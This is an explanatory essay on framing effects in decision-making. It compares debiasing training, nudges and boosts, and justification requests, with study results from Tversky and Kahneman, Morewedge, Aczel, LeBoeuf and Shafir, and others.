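# Training people to recognize framing versus having advisers correct frames for them

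## What is a framing effect, and who can act against it?

A framing effect is a change in judgment or choice that comes from the wording of a description, not from any change in the facts. Psychologists have studied such effects since the early 1980s. They matter outside the laboratory because people make many of their hardest choices, such as those about surgery, savings or insurance, based on someone else's description. That description has usually come from a doctor, salesperson or official, and increasingly it comes from an AI system. One remedy is to teach people to recognize a frame and keep it from influencing their judgment. Another is to have the adviser describe the options fairly and correct slanted descriptions, so that people have less framing to deal with themselves.

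The standard demonstration is a problem that Tversky and Kahneman gave to university students in class and reported in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981). The United States is preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people and must choose between two programmes. A group of 152 students read that under Programme A "200 people will be saved", while Programme B has a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 percent chose A. Another 155 students read the same story with the options reworded in terms of deaths. Under Programme C, 400 people die, while under Programme D there is a one-in-three chance that nobody dies and a two-in-three chance that all 600 do. Only 22 percent of this group chose the sure option, C.

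The two versions are equivalent because, with 600 people at risk, saving 200 means losing 400. Programme A is therefore the same as C, and B is the same as D. All four programmes also leave 200 survivors on average, so neither the sure programme nor the gamble has a better expected result, and a person can reasonably prefer either. It is much harder to defend preferring the sure programme in one wording and the gamble in the other, and the 50-point gap between the groups implies that many people would do that. Tversky and Kahneman saw the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

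Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss matters slightly less than the one before. People who read "saved" tend to count up from everybody dead, while people who read "die" tend to count down from everybody alive. If, for illustration, the felt value of a number of lives is its square root, saving 200 for certain is worth about 14.1 and a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth about 8.2, so people prefer the sure programme. Losing 400 for certain feels like a loss of 20 and a two-thirds chance of losing 600 feels like a loss of about 16.3, so people prefer the gamble.

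### How large the effect is

The original fifty-point gap was larger than the average in later studies. *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects* (Kühberger, 2023) cites a meta-analysis of more than 40 studies that used problems like the original. In those studies, 63 percent of people chose the sure option when it was described as a gain and 41 percent when it was described as a loss, a gap of 22 points. A later project varied the subject matter, numbers, probabilities and layout, and still found an average gap of about 26 points.

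Researchers also express the effect as Cohen's d, the difference between two groups in standard deviations. Kühberger's 1998 meta-analysis of many kinds of framing task found 0.31. An update twenty years later, corrected for journals' tendency to publish only positive results, found 0.52, even though such corrections normally lower an estimate. The Many Labs replication project, which pooled every laboratory's results whatever they were, found 0.60 for the disease problem, and a survey of more than 100,000 people in 49 countries found a similar effect. So the effect is perhaps half as big as the 1981 figures suggest, but very reliable.

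Wording does not necessarily influence people on every matter. Messages that stress the benefits of acting differ in persuasiveness from those that stress the harms of not acting by only about 0.10. Across 25 studies of food, positive descriptions improved people's attitudes considerably (0.82) but barely changed what they intended to do (0.05). No type of person is reliably immune to framing, either. Kühberger found no consistent link between susceptibility and thinking style, and only small effects of skill with numbers, which gives little reason to expect clever users to protect themselves.

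A fair criticism of the original problem is that its options are described unequally. The description of the sure programme includes the 200 people saved but omits the other 400, whereas the description of the gamble includes both outcomes. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, traced some of the effect to such mismatches. In a replication with 1,697 participants, 477 of whom chose between completely described options, DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, still found an effect. Yet the effect vanished in an earlier experiment that Kühberger describes, where the sure option read "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die". Kühberger could not tell whether adding the second number or adding the word "die" had removed the effect. DeKay's result suggests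 it was the wording, since complete descriptions alone did not remove it.

### Equivalency and emphasis

The disease problem is a case of equivalency framing, in which two descriptions are logically the same. Ground beef that is 80 percent lean is 20 percent fat, so anyone who knows one figure can work out the other. In emphasis framing, the descriptions stress different considerations, and neither follows from the other. For example, a politician can present government aid to the poor as a humanitarian act or as a strain on public spending. Both descriptions may be true, and a listener who changes their mind after hearing the second has arguably learned something or been reminded of it.

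An adviser can undo an equivalency frame mechanically, by stating the complement. An emphasis frame, such as presenting an issue as humanitarian rather than budgetary, has no mechanical correction, because someone has to judge which considerations matter enough to mention and how much space to give each. Emphasis framing is also studied more often. Of 380 papers on framing published between 1997 and 2007, about 60 percent dealt with emphasis and about 20 percent with equivalency. Researchers disagree about whether every framing effect is an error that needs correcting.

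### Changing the user or changing the adviser

According to Tversky and Kahneman, the frame a person adopts depends partly on how the problem is formulated and partly on the person's norms, habits and characteristics. An intervention can therefore target either the formulation or the person.

A user-side measure changes the person who receives the advice. It may be an instruction to restate the options, a warning, a request to justify the choice, or debiasing training, which is teaching, practice and feedback intended to make someone less prone to a known error. An adviser-side measure changes how the adviser describes the options and requires no effort from the user. It is called a framing mandate if a rule, professional standard or design specification requires the adviser to describe options in a certain way or to correct slanted descriptions. For example, if a surgeon says that 90 percent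 of patients survive an operation, a user-side measure would teach the patient to ask about the other 10 percent, while an adviser-side measure would have the surgeon give both figures without being asked.

The user-side approach needs attention and effort from every user on every occasion, and users get no signal that a frame is affecting them. Tversky and Kahneman observed that people with a definite preference are normally unaware that another frame exists. Still, changing how users think through a choice can weaken the frame's effect. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) examines the idea that people build a preference by asking themselves a series of questions, with the early questions carrying more weight. Changing the order of the questions cut the effect of the frame on choice from a d of 0.92 to 0.39, which is a large reduction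 but leaves a considerable framing effect.

Relying on advisers to correct frames requires effort from far fewer people than training does, but whoever chooses the description must be both competent and well-meaning. People who understand framing can use it for their own benefit. When American legislators debated letting shops pass on the cost of card payments, the credit-card industry asked that the price difference be called a cash discount rather than a credit-card surcharge. The sums were identical, but people mind paying a surcharge more than missing a discount, and the industry evidently knew this. Mistakes by advisers can also affect more people. A user's lapse of attention harms only that user, while a bad description from a widely used adviser reaches everyone who relies on it, including people with no practice in spotting one.

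### Nudges, boosts and the quarrel over them

Public policy researchers have argued for years about a similar choice, between nudges and boosts. Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein define a nudge as a feature of the choice architecture (the way options are laid out) that alters behaviour predictably without forbidding anything or changing financial incentives much. Automatic enrolment in a pension plan is the usual example. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff (2017) contrast nudges, which act on behaviour directly, with boosts, which build competences that people can use as they see fit. They say a nudge designer can choose between semantically equivalent statements, so an equivalency frame can itself be a nudge. A boost works only with the person's active cooperation, so its purpose has to be transparent and people can refuse it.

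Herzog and Hertwig (2025), in *Boosting*, show how converting percentages into counts can make a problem easier. Suppose 10 percent of the walk-in patients at a clinic have sepsis. Certain symptoms appear in 80 percent of patients with sepsis and 10 percent of those without it. Most people find it hard to work out how likely sepsis is in a patient with the symptoms until they picture 100 patients. Eight of the ten with sepsis show the symptoms, and so do nine of the ninety without it. So 8 of the 17 patients with the symptoms, or 47 percent, have sepsis. People who learned to make this conversion themselves did it just as well 15 weeks later.

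A clinic could instead print the counts from the start. Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff call that a short-term boost, because it improves understanding of the problem at hand but leaves no skill behind. An adviser-side measure is therefore not always a nudge, since an adviser may change a description to be understood rather than to steer. To distinguish nudges from boosts in practice, Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff propose removing the measure. If behaviour reverts, the measure was probably a nudge, and if the change persists, it was more likely a boost.

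The main argument for using boosts against framing is that nudges depend on benevolent designers. Herzog and Hertwig consider nudging questionable where the designers may not be benevolent, where private firms can build harmful choice architectures, or where people's goals are uncertain, conflicting or very different from one another. Even a well-meaning government does not control how drug companies, doctors and patient groups present health statistics. A citizen with the relevant skill has some protection in all these encounters, including those that regulators never reach.

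One objection to boosts is that they require too much of people, and Herzog and Hertwig accept much of it. A boost helps only people who are able and motivated to use it, so it may leave out less educated or more disadvantaged people and widen the gap between them and everyone else. Boosts can also shift blame onto individuals. For instance, credit-card companies have pushed for financial literacy lessons in schools, which can be read as an attempt to keep regulators away.

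In *The ethics of boost*, the philosopher Luc Bovens (2025) raises a related doubt about whether improving people is an efficient way to improve societies. "Nudge takes people as they are. Boost takes people as they might be", he writes. Bovens argues that if people may ask their spouses to plan healthier meals for them, citizens may ask an elected government to nudge them, provided that the nudges are transparent and easy to resist. He also questions whether more understanding is always the right aim. According to the British health service, for every 200 women who go for breast screening, one avoids death from breast cancer and three are treated for a cancer that would never have threatened their lives. The service declined to publish a graphic showing these trade-offs in more detail, possibly because it feared that women would stay away. Bovens is prepared to "boost a bit less to save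 a few more lives".

Hertwig, Michie and colleagues (2025), in *A reply to Luc Bovens*, answer that the graphic gave too little information because it left out false alarms. They add that it would be unwise to let interested parties, or paternalists who ignore differences in preference, settle such trade-offs for other people. I think they are right about who should decide, but their reply does less to address the point about effort.

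Both camps accept a mixture of policies. In *It's time we put agency into behavioural public policy*, Banerjee, Grüne-Yanoff and colleagues (2024) discuss one hybrid, "nudge+", which steers people while inviting them to think about the steering. Researchers have seldom tested the pure versions side by side on framing. In *Nudge Versus Boost*, Sims and Müller (2018) deny that the distinction between nudges and boosts makes a normative difference, and Bovens likewise wants to judge each policy by its details.

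### Four tests of independent judgment

Much of this quarrel is about independence, a word that can cover several different abilities. Four tests keep them apart.

Stability across descriptions means that a person makes the same choice whichever of two equivalent wordings they see. Experimenters check it by comparing answers to the two versions. This standard applies strictly only to equivalency framing, because a wording that adds a new consideration can give someone a good reason to change their mind. Catching the adviser's errors means noticing when the adviser has a figure wrong or has omitted something important. An experimenter can measure this by planting a mistake and counting how many people go along with it. Performance without the adviser is how well the person judges once the help is gone, which is close to Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's criterion of taking the measure away.

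The remaining test, fit with the person's own considered values, is the hardest to measure, and consistency does not guarantee it. In one of Tversky and Kahneman's problems, 73 percent of respondents made a pair of choices that left them $10 worse off, whatever happened, than another available pair. When a new group saw the pairs added up, all 86 people took the better one. Comparing the frames showed which choice was better in that problem, but it does not in the disease problem. Someone who reads both versions of the disease problem learns that they must give up one of two preferences, but not which one. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that asking "What will I feel then?" can be a better guide than asking "What do I want now?", though that too is a question only the chooser can answer.

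A person can pass the test of stability and fail the others. Imagine a man of 78 who is considering heart surgery and does whatever his AI adviser recommends. The adviser converts every leaflet into the same table before recommending anything, so his choice is stable, and he agrees to the operation whether the hospital writes that 90 percent survive or that 10 percent die. But the adviser took its survival figures from patients in their fifties, and he does not notice. When he later has to decide about a second procedure without the adviser, the leaflet's wording sways him as much as it would anyone else. The adviser also ranks treatments by years of survival, but he cares most about spending the coming winter in his own house, and nobody asked him about that.

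## Does teaching people about framing protect them, and does the protection last?

The 78-year-old heart patient chose consistently only while his adviser was rewriting the leaflets for him. Training is the usual proposal for people who have to read descriptions alone. To help such a patient, its effect would have to last through the months between the lesson and the leaflet (retention) and carry over to a medical decision that looks nothing like the classroom exercises (transfer). Most experiments on training have tested people minutes after the lesson, on problems like those in the lesson, so they provide little evidence about either.

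### What the training consists of

In 1982 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff listed four things a trainer can do about a bias: warn people that it exists, teach them which way it skews answers, give them feedback on their own answers, and provide extended coaching, which adds practice and strategies for avoiding the error. Later researchers have built on this list, including Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues in *Debiasing Decisions* (2015). A lecture or leaflet can deliver the warning and the explanation of direction cheaply. Feedback and coaching cost more because a person or software has to monitor each learner's mistakes.

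For framing, the trainer would warn the patient that the wording of survival figures can change his decision. The lesson on direction would cover how "90 percent survive" tends to make an operation look more attractive than "10 percent die". For feedback, the patient would answer both versions some time apart, and the trainer would show him where his answers differ. In coaching, he would then practise on many kinds of description, each time working out the figure the writer left out.

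Feedback is harder to get for framing than for most errors. Someone who is overconfident about general knowledge can look up the answers. In the disease problem, neither programme is the right answer, so the effect can be detected only by comparing answers to the two wordings, and outside an experiment people normally see just one. A doctor or an investor could work for decades without finding out that a description had swayed them.

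### Training against framing itself

A warning is the cheapest component. Cheng and Wu (2010), in *Debiasing the framing effect*, studied warnings together with involvement, meaning how much a decision matters to the person making it, in an experiment on online shopping. The pairing makes sense, because a warning asks for extra thought, and someone buying a thing they hardly care about has little reason to supply it. Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet (2021), in *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions*, cite the experiment as one of those that measured the effect straight after the intervention and on the same type of task. Whatever a warning achieves under those conditions, the shopper has only just read it. In another shop a month later they would have to remember it unprompted. (If the adviser doing the framing is an AI system, forewarning raises further problems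 of its own.)

Teaching statistics is a less direct method. Many framing problems involve probabilities and samples, so people who understand these might see through the wording. Borracci, Arribalzaga and Thierer (2020), in *Training in statistical analysis reduces the framing effect among medical students*, tested this in Argentina with 95 second-year medical students and 100 second-year residents, who are doctors in specialist training. The students took a semester-long biostatistics course, and the residents took a two-month one. Both groups answered a questionnaire about medical choices before and after the course, and the teachers never mentioned the questionnaire in class. Seventy-nine students and 93 residents gave complete answers.

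One question was the disease problem, with H1N1 influenza as the disease, and every student answered both wordings. Before the course, 66 percent chose the sure programme when it was described as saving 200 people, and 54 percent when it was described as letting 400 die. After the course, the figures were 54 and 58 percent. The gap changed from 12 points in the usual direction to 4 points in the opposite direction, and Borracci and colleagues conclude that the students reversed the effect.

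The samples are too small to support that conclusion. The students' odds ratio, where 1 means that the wording makes no difference, went from 1.84 at the start (95 percent confidence interval 0.93 to 3.65) to 0.85 at the end (0.44 to 1.63). Both intervals include 1, so the data are compatible with no framing effect at the start and no reversal at the end. The gap among the residents was 17 points before the course and 11 points after it, a change too small to mean much in a group of that size. Even a real reversal would not be much of a success, because a student who leans the other way is still responding to the wording.

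The students improved most on a question about large and small hospitals, which tests whether people know that small samples vary more. The share who answered correctly rose from 22 to 61 percent among students and from 16 to 26 percent among residents. Borracci and colleagues class this as a framing effect, but the question has one correct answer, which the course teaches, and it does not compare two descriptions of the same facts. Another question described a drug's effect either positively or negatively, which is much closer to what a patient reads in a leaflet. The effect of that wording fell only from a d of 0.65 to 0.55 among students, and it grew from 0.71 to 1.03 among residents. The study had no untrained group, and the researchers could not match each person's two questionnaires because the answers were anonymous. Some of the changes, in either direction, may come from answering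 the same questions twice.

In *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?*, Aczel, Bago and colleagues (2015) randomly assigned 154 Hungarian students to two training groups of 50 and an untrained group of 54, and waited four weeks before testing them again. The three-hour training sessions covered ten biases. One group learned about framing from a presentation that explained the error, gave a real-life example and described techniques for avoiding it.

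The other group learned about framing by analogy. In pairs or groups of three, the students looked for what seemingly different stories had in common before being told the principle behind them. They recalled or imagined situations in which they might make the error, and discussed how they would use the avoidance techniques in their own lives. The theory is that people who discover a pattern for themselves will recognize it more easily in new situations.

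Neither method produced a detectable gain on framing (p = 0.59, so differences at least this large would occur more than half the time even if the training did nothing). Students who learned by analogy did better than the untrained group on a combined score for four statistical errors, but when Aczel and colleagues analysed each error separately, they found an improvement only in neglect of sample size.

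This does not prove that framing training doesn't last. The students answered one framing task before the training and one after it. Each task had four possible answers, one of them correct, so a student who guessed correctly scored the same as one who understood the task. Students also had only 30 to 60 seconds per question, which gives someone who has learned to stop and restate the options little time to do so.

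The groups were also small. Half of the students got the framing task right before any training. When two groups of 50 perform at about that level, the difference between them has a margin of error of roughly 20 percentage points, so the experiment would probably have missed an increase in the success rate from 50 to 65 percent. And since nobody tested the students at the end of the session, the experiment cannot show whether the training had no effect or had one that faded.

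Still, Aczel and colleagues offer a plausible reason why teaching reduced the statistical errors but not the others. People make some errors because they lack a rule, and others because they have the knowledge but do not override their first answer. Equivalency framing seems to cause the second kind. Almost any adult can work out that if 90 percent of patients survive, 10 percent die, but people go wrong because it does not occur to them to do the subtraction. A course in probability will not necessarily change that. The Argentine results fit this explanation, with a large gain on the hospital question and little or none on the description of the drug.

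### Lasting gains on other biases

The best evidence that a short course can have lasting effects comes from two experiments by Morewedge and colleagues. An American intelligence research agency funded them and chose six biases that it thought harmed its analysts' work. The first experiment covered confirmation bias (favouring evidence for what one already believes), the fundamental attribution error (explaining people's behaviour by their character and overlooking their circumstances) and the bias blind spot (thinking oneself less biased than other people). The second covered anchoring on the first number seen, judging probability by resemblance, and assuming that others think and feel as one does. Framing was not among the six, so applying these results to it is a guess.

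Participants either watched a 30-minute video or played a computer game for about an hour. The video explained each bias, showed actors displaying it and suggested ways to avoid it. In the first game, players searched for a missing neighbour and made decisions on limited evidence, which tends to elicit the biases. After each of the three levels, the game showed players how biased their decisions were, explained the errors and gave them practice problems with immediate feedback. The game thus used all four of Fischhoff's components, while the video left out the feedback.

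In the first experiment, players' bias scores fell by 46 percent and were still 35 percent below the starting level eight weeks later. In the second, they fell by 32 percent and were still 24 percent below the starting level twelve weeks later. The videos had smaller effects. Viewers' scores fell by 19 percent immediately in the first experiment and were 20 percent below the starting level at the follow-up. In the second, they fell by 26 percent immediately and were 19 percent below the starting level at the follow-up.

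Immediately after the first experiment's training, viewers scored 69 out of 100 on a test of recognizing the biases and telling them apart, while players scored 59. Yet the players showed less bias. Naming an error and avoiding it appear to be separate skills, so a course on framing that ended with an exam on definitions might produce people who pass the exam but choose as they did before.

Neither experiment had an untrained group, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the tests. Korteling and colleagues summarize a later study by other researchers that supports this. People who had watched a video unrelated to bias were less biased eight weeks later than right after watching it, although the games produced a larger improvement. About a fifth of the participants in Morewedge and colleagues' experiments did not complete the follow-up. Korteling and colleagues also judged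 the anchoring questions too inconsistent with one another for those results to be meaningful.

Some evidence suggests that the training transferred to new kinds of problem. The first game taught players about three forms of confirmation bias, and the tests covered six. Immediately after playing, people had improved as much on the untaught forms (d = 0.79) as on the taught ones (d = 0.78), and at eight weeks the gain on the untaught forms was, if anything, larger. These results are consistent with players having learned something general, but greater familiarity with the tests could produce much the same pattern.

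Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2019), in *Debiasing Training Transfers to Improve Decision Making in the Field*, set a harder test. They offered the first game to graduate business students at the French school HEC Paris, who knew only that it might improve their managerial decisions. The same students also had to solve a business case, modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger, in an ordinary class with a different teacher and no mention of the game. Each student played the head of a motor-racing team who had to either enter a race and risk an expensive engine failure or withdraw at a guaranteed cost. The story and the payoffs favoured racing, but the engine was almost certain to fail in that day's cold. Students could see this only by comparing a graph of engine failures at various temperatures with a separate graph of races without failures.

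Of the 182 students who had already played the game, 58.8 percent chose to race, compared with 72.2 percent of the 108 who had not. Sellier and colleagues first reported this as a 29 percent reduction. The journal's current abstract for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* gives 19 percent, which matches the raw figures, since the 13.4-point difference is 19 percent of 72.2. The training therefore changed the decision of about one student in seven or eight, and most of the trained students still chose to race, which was the worse choice.

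The timetable determined who trained before the case and who trained after it, so the earlier group might have been keener or more able. Sellier and colleagues checked for this in two ways. The effect remained after they controlled for grades, work experience and scores on a test of reflective thinking. They also looked at only the 50 students who had trained within a day before or after the case, who should have been much alike. Half of those trained before the case chose to race, against 86 percent of those not yet trained. These checks make selection an unlikely explanation, though random assignment would have been better.

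The effect of training also seemed to last reasonably well. Of the students who had trained up to 11 days before the case, 57 percent raced, compared with 63 percent of those who had trained about six or seven weeks before it. Chance could easily produce that difference, but the second group had only 57 members, so the effect may have faded somewhat.

In their written explanations, trained students gave fewer arguments for racing than untrained ones (1.45 on average against 2.07) and only slightly more arguments against it (1.23 against 1.08). They seem to have put less effort into arguing for the choice that the story favoured. Sellier and colleagues caution that students may have come up with their arguments after deciding.

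Nobody designed this as a test of framing, but it resembles one. The story stresses the reasons to race, and each graph contains half of the information. A student who compares the second graph is doing roughly what a patient does when he hears a survival rate and asks about deaths. It is reasonable to hope that a similar game could teach that habit. But the students' task was easier than the patient's in one respect, because they had both graphs in front of them and the comparison gave a definite answer.

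### What the reviews add

Results from a single game should not count for too much, and the wider evidence is more modest. Swaryandini, Graham and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of educational approaches to reduce cognitive biases*, found 54 randomized trials of debiasing lessons for students, with 10,941 participants. Across the 41 studies in their main analysis, the lessons reduced bias by an average of 0.26 on a measure called g (nearly the same as d), with a confidence interval from 0.14 to 0.39. An effect that size would put the average trained student ahead of about 60 percent of untrained ones. The true average may well be smaller, because every trial had an unclear or high risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in its design or reporting could have distorted the result, and there were some signs that unsuccessful trials had stayed unpublished.

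Such an average mixes good lessons with bad ones. Michael Noetel, one of the reviewers, said in a University of Queensland statement (2025) that engaging practice with feedback works better than lessons that only explain what bias is, which is consistent with the advantage of games over videos. But members of the review team write in *Was Elon Right About Cognitive Biases?* that confirmation bias was almost impossible to shift, although the game in Paris reduced it.

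Korteling and colleagues suggest a way to reconcile the two. They note that the Paris study measured only one narrow part of confirmation bias, the way people test a hypothesis. Students may have learned a "trick" for problems of that type while keeping their general preference for evidence that supports their views. When Korteling and colleagues searched for training with lasting effects, they found only 12 studies that had tested people at least two weeks later. Eleven of those used games or videos, mostly to reduce the same few biases that interest intelligence agencies. Only one, the experiment by Aczel and colleagues, included framing. The reviewers count only the Paris study as a test of transfer to realistic conditions, and they conclude that there is not enough evidence that such training substantially improves real decisions.

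They misstate the Paris result when they say that transfer occurred in about 19 percent of the students. That figure is the relative fall in the share who raced. The share of students who changed their decision was closer to 13 percent, which strengthens their case for caution.

The complaint about tricks is less damaging for equivalency framing than for confirmation bias. Asking for the other number is a trick, but people who used it reliably would at least see both descriptions before choosing, though they might still choose inconsistently. Korteling and colleagues doubt that any course can have a very deep effect, because they trace biases to the way the brain works. They argue that information keeps affecting later judgments once it has entered the brain, and that nobody can delete it on command, which implies that a frame will keep some of its influence even after the reader notices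 it. This seems right, and it matches the query-theory experiments, which weakened the framing effect without removing it. But a partial reduction would still be worth having if training could make it last.

Research on health decisions is more encouraging. *Debiasing Health-Related Judgments and Decision Making* reports that 60 of 87 studies found an intervention at least partly successful. Some of the interventions targeted framing effects. However, partial success is a lenient standard, and the count does not show how large the gains were or how long they lasted.

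### Experts as a natural test

Researchers have tested whether professional training protects doctors, economists, and philosophers from framing, with mostly discouraging results. Their years of training might be expected to protect them better than an hour of instruction would, because doctors work with survival figures, economists study incentives, and philosophers practise looking for inconsistencies in arguments.

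Barbara McNeil and colleagues (1982) asked 424 physicians, 491 graduate students and 238 patients to imagine that they had lung cancer and choose between surgery and radiation. Surgery carries some risk of dying at once, while radiation avoids that risk but gives a lower chance of being alive in five years. In all three groups, surgery was more popular when the figures gave the chances of living than when they gave the chances of dying. Despite their medical training, the physicians were not noticeably less affected by the wording than the patients. When the researchers named the treatments and gave the odds, 84 percent of physicians chose surgery if they saw the chances of living, and 50 percent if they saw the chances of dying.

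Simon Gächter and colleagues (2009) studied experimental economists, some of whom research framing, as they registered for a conference. The fee was lower for those who registered early. Some economists read that this was a discount for registering early, and others that there was a penalty for registering late. Among doctoral students, 93 percent of those who read about the penalty registered early, compared with 67 percent of those who read about the discount. The wording had no clear effect on senior economists. Long experience may have protected them, but they may also have had employers who paid the fee, or settled habits about when to register.

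Studies of philosophers give the most reason to doubt that teaching people about framing protects them. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman (2012) found that the order in which philosophers read moral dilemmas shifted their verdicts about as much as it shifted those of other academics. That study tested order rather than wording, so their 2015 study included a version of the disease problem. The philosophers again did no better than the comparison group. Those who already knew about loss aversion and framing were just as susceptible, as were those who claimed expertise on the questions involved. Making some participants wait before answering, and encouraging them to think about other ways of describing the case, did not reduce the effect either.

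Many of these philosophers had, in effect, already received Fischhoff's first two components. They knew that the bias existed and which way it pushed, and some got a reminder on the spot. They had probably never had feedback on their own answers, and people are poor at supplying this for themselves. The experiment in *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) found no relation between how biased participants thought they were, compared with others, and how much confirmation bias they showed.

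Expertise does sometimes carry over. In the same experiment, the analysts, who made up more than half of those who assess national risks for one European government, showed less confirmation bias than master's students in risk-related subjects. The difference appeared on problems inside the analysts' field and also, to the researchers' surprise, on problems outside it. Age, education and previous knowledge of cognitive biases did not explain it. A 40-minute session with a lecture and the motor-racing case then reduced confirmation bias in both groups by similar amounts. The experiment had no untrained group and no later test, so it adds little evidence on whether the training's effect lasts.

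The analysts' experience may help them when the philosophers' did not because analysts regularly practice weighing a hypothesis against the evidence. Weather forecasters show more clearly how practice can improve judgment on a specific task. As Morewedge and colleagues note, forecasters judge the chance of rain very accurately, and they find out the next day whether it rained, but they are as overconfident as other people about general knowledge. No profession routinely compares its members' answers to two wordings of the same question, so even a doctor with long experience of reading survival rates gets almost no practice in noticing the effect of the wording.

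### What might make framing training work

Training could still work where expertise fails, because a course can give learners something professional life does not, such as a record of their own inconsistency. A program could give someone the survival version of a treatment choice one week and the mortality version the next, then show them both answers side by side. This would be cheap to build and harder to dismiss than a lecture, since most people will agree that others are easily swayed without applying the lesson to themselves.

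A course also has to teach people when to use what they know. *Critical thinking classes can reduce common biases* (Bishop, Feltz and Conway, 2026) reports unusually durable results from a university course designed to do this. Students first settle on the right way to think about a type of problem, then learn to spot the full range of cases where the rule applies, in what the course calls a "recognition phase" (Florida State University, 2026). The study followed about 400 philosophy students, of whom about 115 took the course, according to the education site Learning and the Brain. The course reduced four errors, such as throwing good money after bad and mistaking correlation for cause, by more than 0.80 standard deviations, and its students still had a clear advantage 16 months later.

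That meets Korteling and colleagues' request for studies that follow people for at least a year. It is much stronger evidence of retention than anything on framing, though framing was not one of the four errors. The comparison students were taking other philosophy courses and may have differed from the start. The tests also asked students to evaluate examples of reasoning, which prompted them to look for mistakes in a way that a hospital leaflet does not.

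For equivalency framing, the solution may be to tie the rule to something visible on the page, such as a percentage, since people can't see a frame itself. One such rule is "When a description gives the share of people with one outcome, work out the share with the other." The people who learned to convert percentages into counts, and could still do it 15 weeks later, had learned a similar rule. It is also more definite than the invitation to consider other descriptions, which failed to help the philosophers. Writing out the missing figure, or listing reasons before choosing, requires a person to do something specific, while someone invited to reflect can simply think about their first answer for a moment.

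Repetition should help too. Of the four game studies with repeated sessions that Korteling and colleagues single out, three found that playing twice reduced bias more than playing once. In one of them, the benefit of the second session did not appear until the test twelve weeks later, so testing people only on the day would have missed it.

None of the 12 studies in that review tested a framing course with these features. A convincing trial would randomly assign people to take the course or not, wait several months, and then present a decision that participants did not recognize as a test. Half of each group would read each wording. If the gap in choices between the two wordings were smaller among trained people than among untrained ones, the training would have worked. The trial would need many more than 50 people per group because it would compare two gaps, each uncertain.

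A rule about percentages would do little to help people recognize emphasis framing. A listener has to know something about aid to the poor to notice that one speech on it leaves out the cost, or that another leaves out the people who would go hungry. A general course on framing cannot teach that kind of knowledge for every subject on which people take advice.

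## Does asking people to justify a choice free it from the frame?

A course on framing helps only people who remember it when they make a decision. A request to justify a choice comes with the decision, so people don't have to remember anything. For example, a hospital could add a line to its consent form asking patients to write down why they want the treatment. Some experiments have found that such requests remove the framing effect, and others that they make no difference. The results seem to depend partly on what people have to write and when they have to write it.

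### Reasons inside the frame and outside it

Suppose the 78-year-old heart patient reads in a leaflet that 90 percent of patients survive the operation, and the form asks for his reasons. He might write, "Nine out of ten people come through it. Those are good odds, the surgeon does this every week, and I want to climb my own stairs again." These reasons are sensible, but his only risk figure comes from the leaflet, and he repeats it as a survival rate. If he had read that 10 percent die, he might have written with equal care, "One in ten dies of it. That's too many at my age, and I can manage without the stairs."

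He could also write: "Out of 100 people who have this operation, 90 are alive afterwards and 10 are dead. If I'm one of the ten, I lose whatever time I had left. I'd risk that to climb the stairs again, but not for a few extra months in bed." Someone who saw only this answer could not tell which leaflet he had read, which is a reasonable test of whether a justification is free of an equivalency frame. He may still choose surgery, but he would probably choose it under either wording.

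*Deep Thoughts and Shallow Frames* (LeBoeuf and Shafir, 2003) describes why some people hope justification will help. If framing effects come from shallow thinking, a patient who has to write down reasons should think harder, notice another way to see the problem and depend less on the wording. The opposing view is that people can't escape a frame by thinking harder, just as they can't escape a visual illusion that way, because the frame supplies the material they think with. The query-theory experiments fit this view fairly well, since the considerations people raise first carry the most weight.

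Extra thought might even strengthen the frame. *On undesirable consequences of thinking* (Igou and Bless, 2007) reports three studies in which framing effects were largest when people were able and motivated to think constructively about the problem. More thought did not enlarge the effect when contextual cues made constructive thinking less necessary. The disease problem leaves gaps, such as the fate of the other 400 people. A conscientious reader will try to fill them, and the word "saved" is one of the few clues available.

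### Experiments that disagree

Takemura's two experiments had conflicting results. In the 1994 study, people who justified their choices showed no framing effect. In the 1993 study, 54 percent of those who gave reasons chose the risky option when they read about gains, and 81 percent did when they read about losses. Takemura did not count this as a framing effect because a majority chose the risky option in both groups. LeBoeuf and Shafir rightly object that a framing effect should be judged by how many choices the wording changes. The 27-point gap is about average for the disease problem when people don't have to justify their choices.

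Researchers often cite Miller and Fagley (1991) as evidence that justifying a choice frees it from the frame. Miller and Fagley reported that the frame affected choices only when they did not ask for a rationale. According to LeBoeuf and Shafir, however, only two of the problems showed that pattern. One showed a framing effect only with a rationale, and the rest showed none either way. Because most of the problems produced no framing effect, the experiment provides little evidence about how to remove one. In an earlier study (1987), Fagley and Miller had asked everyone for reasons and still found framing effects, but without a comparison group they could not tell whether giving reasons had reduced them. Simon, Fagley and Halleran (2004) ran a more direct test with 206 participants, reported in *Decision framing*, and found that asking for a reason had no effect.

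LeBoeuf and Shafir's own experiment covered more problems than the earlier ones. They gave 365 Princeton undergraduates a selection from seven framing problems, each in only one wording, and asked half the students to "briefly tell us the rationale behind your choice". All seven problems produced a framing effect. In the disease problem, 28 percent chose the gamble when they read about lives saved and 68 percent when they read about deaths.

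If justification worked, these gaps should have been smaller among the students who gave reasons. Only one problem showed a reliable difference, and there the gap was larger among those students. When choosing between surgery and radiation for lung cancer, students who explained their choice showed a clear framing effect, while those who only ticked a box showed no reliable one. LeBoeuf and Shafir ran 28 tests of this kind, so this single result may well be due to chance. It is still discouraging for the hospital with the new consent form, because this was the problem most like the one its patients face.

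An online experiment with 1,748 people makes it less likely that the students simply wrote a quick sentence without thinking any harder. *Activating reflective thinking with decision justification and debiasing training* compares five ways of making people reflect against two control groups. Asking people to justify their decisions produced a detectable improvement, as did a brief debiasing training. Making them wait did not, nor did having them recall a memory.

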